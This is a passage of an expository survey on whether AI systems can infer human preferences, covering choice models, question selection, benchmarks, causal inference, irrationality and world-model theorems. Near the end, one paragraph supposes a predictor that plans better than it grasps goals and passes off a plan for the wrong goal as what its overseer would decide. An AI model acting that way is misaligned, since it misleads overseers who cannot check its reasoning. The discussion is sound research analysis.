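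In practice, the assistant would see single choices rather than percentages. Each choice only makes some weights more plausible than others, so the assistant would need more than two choices. The choices also have to cover both dimensions. Ten decisions about watches could show how much Ana cares about family history but nothing about how she feels about bulk.

A model like this is meant to capture the person-by-item signal, which contains most of the stable differences between people, using a handful of numbers per person. This works only to the extent that people's tastes follow the shared dimensions. Suppose Ana cares about this piano because her grandmother once taught her a song on it. If another piano had the same family history and bulk but no song, the model would give both the same utility, whatever her weights were. It would predict a 50% chance of her choosing each one, even after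 she had chosen the one with the song a hundred times. A taste that few people share is unlikely to get its own dimension, because the program selects the dimensions that best explain everyone's choices.

The model may also explain such a taste incorrectly. If the things Ana keeps for their songs happen to be large, the model will infer that she doesn't mind bulk. That explanation would fit her past choices well, but it might lead the model to predict that she wants the exercise bike.

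Choosing one option over another also doesn't show whether someone likes either. *PerSPL* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. If Ana chose the piano over the bookcase, she might want both or neither. The assistant would learn more from choices where she could also take neither.

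Recent personalised reward models address the shortage of answers in different ways. *PerSPL* supplements each user's few comparisons with a large shared pool of replies that nobody has compared, although new users still have to provide some comparisons. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates users' shared preferences from their differences so that researchers can study each. Its method is meant to be more accurate than a shared reward model on PRISM and Community Alignment, two collections of people's choices between chatbot replies. Dimensions learned from such choices might include formality or length, but they probably wouldn't include how someone feels about heirlooms, so the assistant would need other data to learn useful dimensions.

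### Choosing the next question

An assistant that can ask only one question should ask the one it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Suppose Ana's flight hasn't taken off yet, and the assistant knows that the family is clearing her grandmother's house. It gives a 50% chance to each of two hypotheses. The *keepsake* hypothesis is that Ana keeps things because they belonged to her family. The *use* hypothesis is that she keeps things only if she will use them. Her watch repairs fit both, since the watch was her grandfather's and she wears it.

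We can measure its uncertainty in bits. If the keepsake hypothesis has probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This uncertainty is 1 bit when p is 50%, about 0.47 bits when p is 90% or 10%, and 0 when the assistant is certain. The *expected information gain* of a question is the uncertainty before asking it minus the average uncertainty after hearing the answer.

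One candidate question is "Would you keep the watch if it stopped for good?" Suppose the chance that Ana would say yes is 90% under the keepsake hypothesis and 10% under the use hypothesis. A yes raises the probability of the keepsake hypothesis from 50% to 90%, and a no lowers it to 10%. Either answer reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits.

Another candidate is "Do you like piano music?" Suppose the chance of a yes is 60% under the keepsake hypothesis and 50% under the use hypothesis. A yes raises the keepsake hypothesis only to about 55%, and a no lowers it to about 44%. On average, 0.993 bits of uncertainty remain, a gain of 0.007 bits. The question about the watch is therefore about seventy times as informative, even though the assistant is almost equally unsure how Ana would answer each one. A question is informative when the hypotheses predict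 different answers to it. The music question sounds relevant, but the chance of a yes is similar under both hypotheses.

The calculation depends on which hypotheses the assistant has thought of. If Ana's real reason is the song and the assistant hasn't considered it, her answer about the watch could make the assistant more confident in a wrong explanation. The hypotheses also need to lead to different decisions. If Ana would accept the piano under both, learning which is true wouldn't help the assistant reply to the cousin. Whether any question is worth asking her also depends on how disruptive the interruption would be.

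### Language models that ask the questions

A language model can write its own questions instead of choosing from a list. Belinda Li and colleagues introduced this approach in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). Their model asked people about their preferences and used the answers to predict their judgments on new cases. They tested it on content recommendation, moral reasoning and checking the format of email addresses. Questioning people was often more informative than having them write their own instructions, but Su and colleagues note that it brought no significant gain on the moral questions.

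Results from 2026 on adapting questions to each person are mostly disappointing. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* found that digital twins built from adaptive interviews predicted marketing ratings no better than those built from a fixed questionnaire. But different people took the interview and the questionnaire, and the two collected different amounts of information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the questions.

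Su and colleagues compared the two kinds of follow-up question more closely by asking the same 26 people both. The adaptive questions quoted the participant's own words and followed up on whatever seemed unclear, inconsistent, emotional or characteristic. The four fixed questions were the same for everyone and covered things like a forced compromise, or a rule participants held and a time they broke it. GPT-5 scored 40.2% on the dilemmas with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be chance. It cited the fixed answers in 59% of its explanations and the adaptive ones in 38%, but was no more accurate with the fixed answers.

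Adapting the questions may matter more when there are few of them. Su and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which adaptive questioning did better only when there were few questions. A plausible reason is that a long fixed list will include most of the useful questions anyway.

Across all 46 participants, the adaptive follow-ups raised GPT-5's success at guessing a person's Myers–Briggs personality type, with two guesses allowed, from 33% to 54%, but raised its score on the dilemmas by only half a percentage point. The interviewer's questions seem to have narrowed down what kind of person someone was without doing much to narrow down what that person would do, which is what the dilemmas tested.

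Su and colleagues therefore suggest asking about short scenarios with the same structure as the decision being predicted, and about what people have done rather than their ideals. They haven't shown that this works, and their fixed questions, which already did some of this, made no difference. For Ana, it would mean asking about the last time someone offered her something she loved but had no room for.

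## Why past answers do not settle new ones

Two rules can fit all of a person's past choices and still predict different choices next time. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her treatment options, even when she has to wait longer to see them. These doctors all happen to be family doctors. She may value autonomy, meaning a say in her own treatment, or she may just like family doctors. Given a choice between a surgeon who explains everything and a family doctor who explains very little, she will pick the surgeon if she values autonomy and the family doctor if she cares about the specialty.

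Ana's record has the same flaw. The watch she repaired is small and belonged to her grandfather. The bookcase she gave away was large, and suppose it came from a shop. She may keep things that belonged to her family, or she may keep small things. The piano is large and belonged to her grandmother, so she would keep it under the first rule but not under the second.

More choices of the same kind wouldn't help. Bayes' rule gives the odds an assistant should put on autonomy over specialty after seeing the patient's record:

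new odds = old odds × P(record | autonomy) / P(record | specialty)

If both rules make every past choice equally likely, the fraction is 1. An assistant that starts out 60% confident in the autonomy rule is still 60% confident after forty choices. To change its confidence, it needs a choice for which the rules make different predictions, such as the one between the surgeon and the family doctor.

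### Which rule language models follow

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this by putting an invented user's past choices between AI agents into a prompt. The user always prefers an agent with one value and one surface feature to an agent with a different value and a different surface feature. In one example, a user with legal work to do always prefers the agent that avoids harm and gives frequent feedback to the one that corrects past errors and gives little feedback. The test question then swaps the surface features, and the language model must predict whether the user would choose the agent that avoids harm but gives little feedback or the one that corrects errors and gives frequent feedback.

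Six of the values are moral duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and making up for past wrongs. The other five, such as tradition and security, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The surface features included formal or informal address. Online workers rated the candidate features, and the researchers kept twenty that raters saw as shallow and applicable to many situations, with two options that were about equally attractive.

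The nine models were five of OpenAI's from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. On average, they followed the value on 30% of the test questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and followed the surface feature on the other 70%. The lowest rate was 23%, for GPT-4.1-mini, and the highest was 40%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family in three of five comparisons. The rate barely changed as the number of past choices in the prompt rose to forty, which fits the calculation above.

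When the researchers explicitly told the models to go by the deeper value, the average rose slightly, to 33%. When they had the models reason before answering, it fell to 25%, possibly because the reasoning often focused on surface features. Which value was involved made more difference, with models following tradition 51% of the time.

The users are invented and their choices support both rules equally, so there is no correct answer, and these figures don't mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. They also didn't give the test questions to people, who might have followed the surface features too. Online workers who knew which value a user preferred expected the user to choose the matching option 91% of the time, but the models had to work out the value from examples. The models did well on similar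 tasks when the researchers named the values, so they seem to have difficulty recognising a value from a series of choices. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

When the record left both rules open, these models usually chose the more visible feature. That tendency would be worrying in the assistant, which might decline the piano because Ana keeps small things. It would do better to ask her about something small that didn't come from her family, or to ask directly why she kept the watch.

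### Familiar questions and new kinds of question

A held-out test may not reveal that a predictor has learned the wrong rule. Suppose that in all her recorded choices, a patient picked a family doctor who explains her options over a specialist who doesn't. Whichever choices researchers hold out, a model that has learned she values autonomy will predict them correctly, and so will a model that has learned she prefers family doctors. If her next choices are between specialists who explain and family doctors who don't, the two models will make opposite predictions, and one of them will be wrong every time.

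A high score on held-out questions is therefore good evidence about other questions of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about questions of a new kind. Researchers can make the test harder by holding out a whole subject or study instead of random questions, and some fine-tuned models lost most of their advantage on these harder tests. But even a new study usually resembles older ones. Stuart Armstrong's question about whether living Neanderthals should have human rights is much less like anything in a person's record than another survey question would be, and the proposals for safe AI mostly need predictions about unfamiliar questions like that one.

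### Seeing, doing and imagining

The circumstances can also be new when the question is familiar. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that records of what people did generally can't show what they would do if something changed. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining:

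- Seeing: how likely is Ana to accept something, given that a relative offers it in person? Pearl writes this as P(y | x).
- Doing: how likely would she be to accept if her relatives decided to make all their offers in person? This is P(y | do(x)).
- Imagining: she turned down a lamp that a relative offered by email. Would she have accepted it in person? This is P(yₓ | x′, y′), where x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

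In his example, a shop can't tell from its sales data alone what would happen if it doubled a price. Customers may react differently than they did to earlier price rises, because the market was different then.

Suppose Ana's relatives have offered her twenty things:

| | In person | By email |
|---|---|---|
| Family heirlooms | 8 offers, 8 accepted | 2 offers, 2 accepted |
| Other things | 2 offers, none accepted | 8 offers, none accepted |

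Ana accepts heirlooms, and her relatives tend to bring those round themselves. As a result, she said yes to 80% of the offers they made in person and 20% of those they made by email. If the assistant's record contains only how each offer arrived and what she answered, it could conclude that she finds it hard to refuse someone face to face. It would then expect her to accept 80% of offers if her relatives made them all in person, when she would actually accept 50%.

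With the full table, the assistant can get this right by working out the chance of a yes for each kind of thing z and then weighting it by how common that kind is:

P(yes | do(in person)) = Σ P(yes | in person, z) × P(z) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

This works only if nothing besides the kind of thing offered influences both how relatives make the offer and how Ana answers. Pearl points out that the data can't confirm or refute that assumption. The assistant has to base it on something else, such as knowledge of the family.

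Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that for nearly every possible system of causes, data from one level leave questions at the higher levels open. More data or computing power does not help, but partial knowledge of what causes what can sometimes answer them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a version of this problem for single cases, in which several models give the same account of the whole history but predict different effects from a change. It measures how far someone would have to depart from the observed conditions to tell the models apart.

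An experiment answers questions about doing. Ana's relatives could toss a coin before each offer to decide between a visit and an email. If she accepted half the offers either way, they still wouldn't know whether she would have accepted the lamp in person. Perhaps the way of asking never matters and she wants half of what they offer, so she would have refused it in person too. Or perhaps she would accept half of the things only in person and the other half only by email, in which case she would have taken it. Both explanations predict the same experimental results, and nobody can go back and make the original offer differently. Whether Ana would have wanted the piano is the same kind of question once the dealer has taken it.

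Survey records have one advantage over Ana's family history. In the digital twin studies, researchers chose the questions, so participants' tastes didn't affect which ones they saw. But the participants were answering a survey or talking to an interviewer, and almost nothing in those records shows how their answers would change in a grandmother's front room with a dealer waiting outside.

In 2018, Pearl wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before. But today's language models learn from text that includes reports of experiments and people's explanations of why they did things, so a model could have read that people find it harder to refuse face to face. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such text contains knowledge about causes as well as records of behaviour. That knowledge is mostly about people in general,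 though, and when Park and colleagues changed the conditions of their experiments, their twins' answers typically shifted several times more than they should have.

### Telling wants from mistakes

Even if an AI could predict everything Ana would do in every possible circumstance, and her preferences never changed, it might still not know what she wants. People make mistakes, and behaviour alone doesn't show which actions are mistakes.

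Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem mathematically. They are concerned with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers a reward function R, a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. A *planner* p stands for everything that leads from those values to behaviour, including the person's reasoning, habits and biases. The behaviour itself, written π, is what the planner produces from the reward:

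π = p(R)

The AI can observe a person's behaviour, π, and has to work out both their reward, R, and the planner, p, that turns the reward into behaviour. This is a little like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name them. For any behaviour and any reward, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward.

The simplest case is one choice with two options. Ana's watch has stopped, and she can repair it or throw it away. She repairs it. Here are three accounts of why:

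| | Value of repairing | Value of throwing away | How Ana chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | −1 | Takes the option with the higher value | Repairs it |
| Anti-rational | −1 | +1 | Takes the option with the lower value | Repairs it |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Always repairs watches, whatever she values | Repairs it |

All three accounts predict what Ana does, so an AI that only has to predict her behaviour can use any of them. But they differ on what she would want if she made no mistakes. An AI that has to do what she would want in that sense should get the watch repaired if she is rational and throw it away if she is anti-rational. If she is indifferent, it can do either. Watching her make more choices doesn't help, because the same three accounts can explain every choice. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows all of her behaviour.

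Ordinary biases create the same problem as the implausible case in which Ana always does the opposite of what she wants. She would turn the piano down on the plane but accept it in her grandmother's front room. Perhaps the piano is worth +2 to her, but on the plane she undervalues it by 3 because she can't picture living with it. Or perhaps it is worth −1, and in the front room grief and the deadline make her overvalue it by 3. Either way, it seems to her to be worth −1 on the plane and +2 in the front room. Both accounts predict the same answers, given with the same strength of feeling, but they lead to different conclusions about whether she should have the piano.

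Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that if the AI can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under at least one of them will be at least half the maximum possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle doesn't find the right account of Ana, even though the anti-rational version of her sounds needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them both.

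Their argument has four steps:

1. Running a planner on its reward produces the behaviour. A program for any pair that fits can therefore be turned into a program for the behaviour by adding very little, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The indifferent account is just a program for the behaviour with a reward of zero attached, so it is close to the simplest possible. So is an account on which Ana is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does, mistakes included.
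3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs. Whatever the right account of Ana is, its opposite is therefore about equally simple.
4. The right account has to contain more than her behaviour, because it has to say which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

The fourth step is an argument rather than a proof. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include how large this effect is for that person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so an account that matches one person's judgment contains information about that judgment as well as about Ana.

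The third step is weaker than it looks. Two accounts that are "about equally simple" can still differ slightly in length, and on the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves an account's probability. If the two minus signs add five bits, the reversed account is 32 times less likely. Simplicity may therefore give some reason to reject the anti-rational Ana, but it gives none to reject the indifferent Ana or the one who wants whatever she does. If the fourth step is right, simplicity favours both of them over the true account.

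Armstrong and Mindermann found that measuring a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three accounts in the table, but that rule has no other justification, and other odd accounts would still satisfy it.

Looking at how someone reaches a decision may help show what they want when their behaviour fits more than one motive. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win money, and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards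 and not on Bob's manner, that would suggest she wants the money. But we would have to work out which processes in her brain represent the cards, because they aren't labelled.

### The easy version of the problem

Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines unlimited computing power and a complete table of what someone would do after seeing any possible sequence of events. The "easy" problem is to use the table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thinks this problem remains wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

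His reason is that the usual way of improving a model, which is to make it more accurate, stops working. A perfectly accurate model of Ana would do exactly what Ana does, which is enough for an AI that only has to match her but not for one that has to choose better than she would. That AI also needs a model of her errors, so that it knows which parts of her behaviour to copy and which to discard. Christiano calls this model of errors "the main affair", and it can't be judged by how accurately the AI predicts what Ana does. He doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is any easier than describing everything they do.

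He makes an exception for narrow tasks. When someone drives from one place to another, it's usually clear what they want, and treating their mistakes as random is accurate enough. An AI can learn a driver's goal this way, but the method probably wouldn't work for designing a city or running a company.

Christiano's approval-directed agent partly avoids the problem, because it predicts how Hugh would rate an action after hours of thought. That rating is behaviour, so the complete table would contain it. The agent doesn't have to separate Hugh's wants from his errors, because it relies on Hugh to correct the errors as he thinks. But this assumes that Hugh's considered answer is closer to what he wants than his first reaction, and his behaviour alone can't show that either.

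### What people assume about each other

People routinely distinguish what someone wants from the mistakes they make. If a man runs for a train and misses it, onlookers conclude that he wanted to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such judgments are common and that people often make the same ones. They explain this by saying that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. But they think an AI given a few of the right assumptions might be able to infer the rest from data.

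Methods that infer preferences already make assumptions of this kind. The Bradley–Terry model, which gave Ana's watch a utility of 2, assumes that people usually choose what they value more. If we reversed the formula to assume that people usually choose what they value less, the same choices would give the watch a utility of −2, and the predictions would be identical.

If we make the strong assumption that a person always acts optimally, watching them in enough different environments can identify their reward function, which represents what they want, apart from changes of scale that don't affect which option is best. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even these observations may not be enough for people who make mistakes.

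Later work often assumes that people plan imperfectly in a particular way. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model a person as someone who plans a limited way ahead, acts on the plan and then plans again. Their program can infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it, because it accounts for some failures under this kind of planning. This result doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, since it depends on an assumption about how the person plans.

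The assumption can also be wrong. Many methods treat mistakes as random, so an AI using them interprets a repeated mistake as a preference. If Ana forgot her grandmother's birthday every year, the AI would conclude that she didn't care about it. A wrong model of mistakes can make an AI very confident in a bad decision, and Armstrong and Mindermann think it is sometimes better for an AI to assume as little as possible.

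Language models may have learned many of the assumptions people share, because people write constantly about what others wanted and where they went wrong. A model could probably infer that the man on the platform wanted to catch the train. It would be less useful where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice between some gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Ana's relatives might disagree in the same way, with some thinking that she realised in the front room what mattered to her and others that she was too upset to decide. Even if a model predicted what each relative would say, those predictions would not be a reason to favour one relative's view over another's.

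## Whether accurate prediction requires a detailed model of the person

Ana's assistant doesn't need to know anything about her to predict that she would refuse to give the dealer her passport, because nearly everyone would refuse. But it might need a model of how she thinks to predict what she would want after thinking about the piano for a week. More detailed models take more data and computing power, and some researchers think that a detailed enough model of a person could itself be a person.

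### Five levels of detail

| Model | What it contains | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | How often people in general give each answer | Would Ana give a dealer her passport? |
| Average plus a few traits | How answers vary with age, politics, attachment to possessions and so on | Are people like Ana more likely than most to keep an heirloom? |
| Causal account | What Ana believes and wants, and how this leads to her choices | Would she still want the piano if she knew the soundboard was cracked? |
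| Simulation of her reasoning | The steps she would go through while thinking | What would she decide after a week, and which arguments would change her mind? |
| Brain emulation | A computer copy of her brain that works the same way | What would she say at noon after a bad night's sleep? |

A more detailed model isn't always more accurate. A causal account that got one of Ana's aims wrong could do worse than the population average, just as the digital twins did worse than the average answer. The extra detail helps most when circumstances change. Traits that predict Ana's survey answers may not predict what she says in her grandmother's front room, but a correct causal account would include how being there affects her.

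Nobody can emulate a human brain yet. An emulated Ana would also need realistic surroundings, since she couldn't react to the front room without seeing it. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, even a perfect emulation wouldn't show which of her choices were mistakes.

### The good regulator theorem

Several theorists have tried to prove that anything that performs well enough must contain a model. The classic attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator, such as a thermostat or an airport control tower, acts to keep outcomes steady while conditions vary. Conant and Ashby thought their theorem also applied to the brain, which would have to learn by forming models of its surroundings.

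Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is the uncertainty H from the example about Ana's watch, extended to any number of outcomes. A perfect thermostat always produces the same temperature, so its entropy is 0. If a regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state of the system, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the regulator can always use the same one without raising the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator has one fixed action for each state of the system, and they call this a model of the system.

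Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem uses "model" in a very weak sense, in which a regulator only needs a fixed action for every state of the system. A shop that never closes ensures that no customer finds it shut, and it would count as a model of its customers even though it does the same thing whatever they do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make this objection, pointing out that the regulator could respond to every state in the same way. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state directly, so it never has to work anything out. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators aren't models, though they consider these needlessly complex.

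Researchers in artificial life have built many simple creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) account for these creatures by redefining what it means to have a model. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them based on what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, and two observers may attribute different beliefs to the same system. For example, an observer could interpret the shop as believing that customers might come at any time, which doesn't help predict when they will come.

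Wentworth's own version of the theorem is closer to Ana's case. His regulator receives some data, keeps a summary, and only later finds out what it has to decide. He proves that under certain conditions the summary must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the possible states of the system, given the data. The regulator has to decide optimally without going back to the original data, and its summary has to be as short as possible. The later decisions also have to be varied enough that any difference in the probabilities would matter to at least one of them.

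If the assistant interviewed Ana and kept only its notes, what it needed to write down would depend on the later questions. It could leave out what she said about politics if they were all going to be about furniture, but if they might be about anything, it would have to keep everything that could affect any answer. But most digital twins still have the person's whole record in the prompt when a question arrives, so they can look for the relevant passages each time and don't have to build a general model of the person beforehand.

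### What general agents must contain

The newer theorems are about world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is ambiguous, and a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the world. Richens and colleagues define it precisely as a model that gives the approximate probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

Richens and colleagues consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. For each goal of up to n steps, the agent's success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. They prove that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out the probabilities of moving between states from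 its choices.

Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. Someone offers it a choice between two goals: push the door 100 times and have it open at most k times, or push it 100 times and have it open more than k times. A competent robot picks "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high, and it switches when k is around 70. The switch reveals the probability even if the robot has no component that looks like a list of probabilities. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

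|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 when the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and within about 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain more accurate information about the world. An agent that only has to achieve goals in its next step can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where it recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

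An earlier theorem is more relevant to predicting people, because it covers tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect what it is predicting. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that has to keep making good decisions after its environment changes. The changes can affect any variable, including hidden ones, and the agent knows which change has happened. They prove that if the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions are enough to reconstruct a complete causal model of everything that affects its success, except in some finely balanced special cases. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causes.

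Their example is a doctor who assesses patients' risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a new treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to see what has changed. To keep assessing risk well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms, not just which symptoms went with which diseases on the old ward.

Work from 2026 relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random or can't see everything, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that agents do well on average, and treats each prediction as a bet. If two outcomes have chances of 90% and 10%, an agent that always bets on the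 less likely one succeeds 89% less often than it could. If the chances are 51% and 49%, it succeeds only 4% less often. An agent can therefore do well on average while ignoring close calls, and it doesn't need distinctions that the tasks never test.

Nayebi also shows that even a perfect model of what each action leads to generally isn't enough to answer the questions Pearl calls imagining, such as whether Ana would have taken the lamp in person.

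A system with a single goal may need very little information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that the best policy for one goal carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions, if every set of transition probabilities is equally likely at the start. With ten states and two actions, that is 10 bits, although a full description of the environment would take 180 probabilities. The proof does not establish what form this information takes inside the agent.

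### From an environment to one person

If we apply these theorems to preference prediction, the assistant is the agent and Ana is the environment. This is only an analogy, because the assistant can't see everything about Ana's state, her habits change over time, and she can't go back to how she was before she heard that the house was being cleared. The 2026 extensions deal with hidden states but still assume a system with fixed rules.

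The theorems also assume a level of performance that nobody has demonstrated for a model of one person. Richens and Everitt's agent copes with changes to any variable, whereas Park and colleagues' twins shifted their answers too much when the conditions changed. The theorems therefore don't show that today's twins contain causal models of the people they represent.

Suppose a future predictor stayed accurate through every change in Ana's circumstances, beliefs and moods. By analogy with Richens and Everitt's result, it would have to contain information about how these affect her answers, roughly the causal account in the table. It wouldn't have to simulate her thoughts step by step or copy her neurons, because a correct summary of their effects would produce the same predictions.

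The result also implies that if a record doesn't contain enough information to work out what causes Ana's answers, no method can guarantee good predictions from that record alone when those causes change. Her family's record of offers was like this, because it left out which things were heirlooms.

### Predicting someone who thinks

Some predictions seem to require the ability to reason. If Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's example, multiplied 17 by 24 with a pencil, a predictor would have to find 408 somehow to predict his answer. When Hugh thinks about a decision for hours, he also keeps choosing what to think about next. He might check the cost, notice a legal problem and drop an option. A predictor that can't tell which thoughts are worth pursuing probably won't reach his conclusion. If this argument is right, predicting a good planner requires planning at least as well as they do, though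 perhaps by different steps.

The argument applies to only some questions about planners. Anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner, but predicting her moves takes someone who plays about as well as she does. If Ana's answer about the piano depends on one strong feeling, the assistant needs to know that feeling but has little to work out. It has much more to work out if she would spend a week comparing removal costs, asking about the soundboard and thinking about her cousin.

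A system trained to predict people could learn to plan without engineers building that in, because planning improves its predictions. This creates a risk if the system becomes better at planning than at working out people's goals. Its predictions would look excellent when Hugh's goals are obvious, but when they aren't, it could present a clever plan for the wrong goal as what Hugh would have decided, and someone who couldn't follow the reasoning might not notice.

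People seem to have a shortcut for predicting what others want. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that we simulate them, partly with the same mental machinery that we use for ourselves. For example, Ana's cousin can imagine standing in the front room and notice her own reaction. Language models are built very differently from brains, but the post observes that they sometimes simulate people reasonably well. It also suggests that some autistic people learn to understand others by working out explicitly what drives them. If so, even among humans, there is more than one way to make the same prediction.

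### The same answers from different machinery

The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument that matching someone's answers doesn't require matching how they think. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could talk like an intelligent person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own because it only looks things up.

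A table of Ana's answers to every possible question under every possible condition would predict her answers perfectly without containing a belief, an aim or a step of reasoning. Christiano assumes a table like this in his "easy" version of the problem of inferring someone's goals.

The example shows that accurate prediction does not *logically* require a model that works like the person, but it is less useful as a guide to building a predictor. If Ana's answer to one question depended on 30 conditions that could each be present or absent, the table would need about a billion entries for that question. With 100 conditions, it would need more than 10³⁰. Any predictor of a manageable size has to use patterns in her answers, and her beliefs and aims may be the most compact way to describe those patterns. Someone would also have to fill in the table, and the only way to find all the entries might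 be to simulate Ana.

Predicting answers to narrow questions doesn't require a detailed model of the person. An assistant that only accepts or declines meetings might do well with a rule that Ana takes no calls before nine. If her decisions about family belongings depended only on family history and bulk, a model with two weights would be enough to predict them. Neither model could predict how she votes, but neither task requires that.

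### How much information a predictor needs

We can calculate the least a predictor must know about someone without assuming anything about how it works. Suppose Ana will answer N yes-or-no questions. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no as far as anyone who doesn't know her can tell, and none of the answers gives any information about the others. Together they contain N bits of information. Now suppose a predictor gets a fraction e of them wrong. Anyone who had its predictions could recover all of Ana's answers if they also knew which predictions were wrong, and specifying the errors takes at most about N × H(e) bits, where H is the uncertainty formula from the example about the watch. The predictions themselves must supply the rest:

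information about Ana ≥ N × (1 − H(e))

With an error rate of 10%, H(e) is about 0.469. To predict 1,000 answers with 90% accuracy, the predictor therefore needs at least 531 bits of information about Ana. That is about 66 bytes, enough to store a short sentence. At 50% accuracy it needs none, since guessing would do as well.

Predicting real answers usually requires less information about the person, because the popular answer is often correct. If 70% of people say yes to each question, predicting 1,000 answers with 90% accuracy requires at least about 412 bits. The minimum is lower still when answers are correlated. If the 1,000 even-odds questions came in 100 groups of ten, and Ana always gave the same answer within a group, 53 bits could be enough. A short description of someone can predict a lot when one fact about them affects many of their answers.

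The bound shows that a predictor doesn't need a huge amount of information about a person, but the information must be relevant to the new questions. A record of 500 answers on five-point scales can hold up to 1,161 bits, more than twice the 531 bits in the bound, but most of the record may be irrelevant to those questions. At the correlation of about 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found, and if the answers follow a bell curve, each prediction contains only about 0.03 bits about the individual, compared with 0.53 for the 90% predictor.

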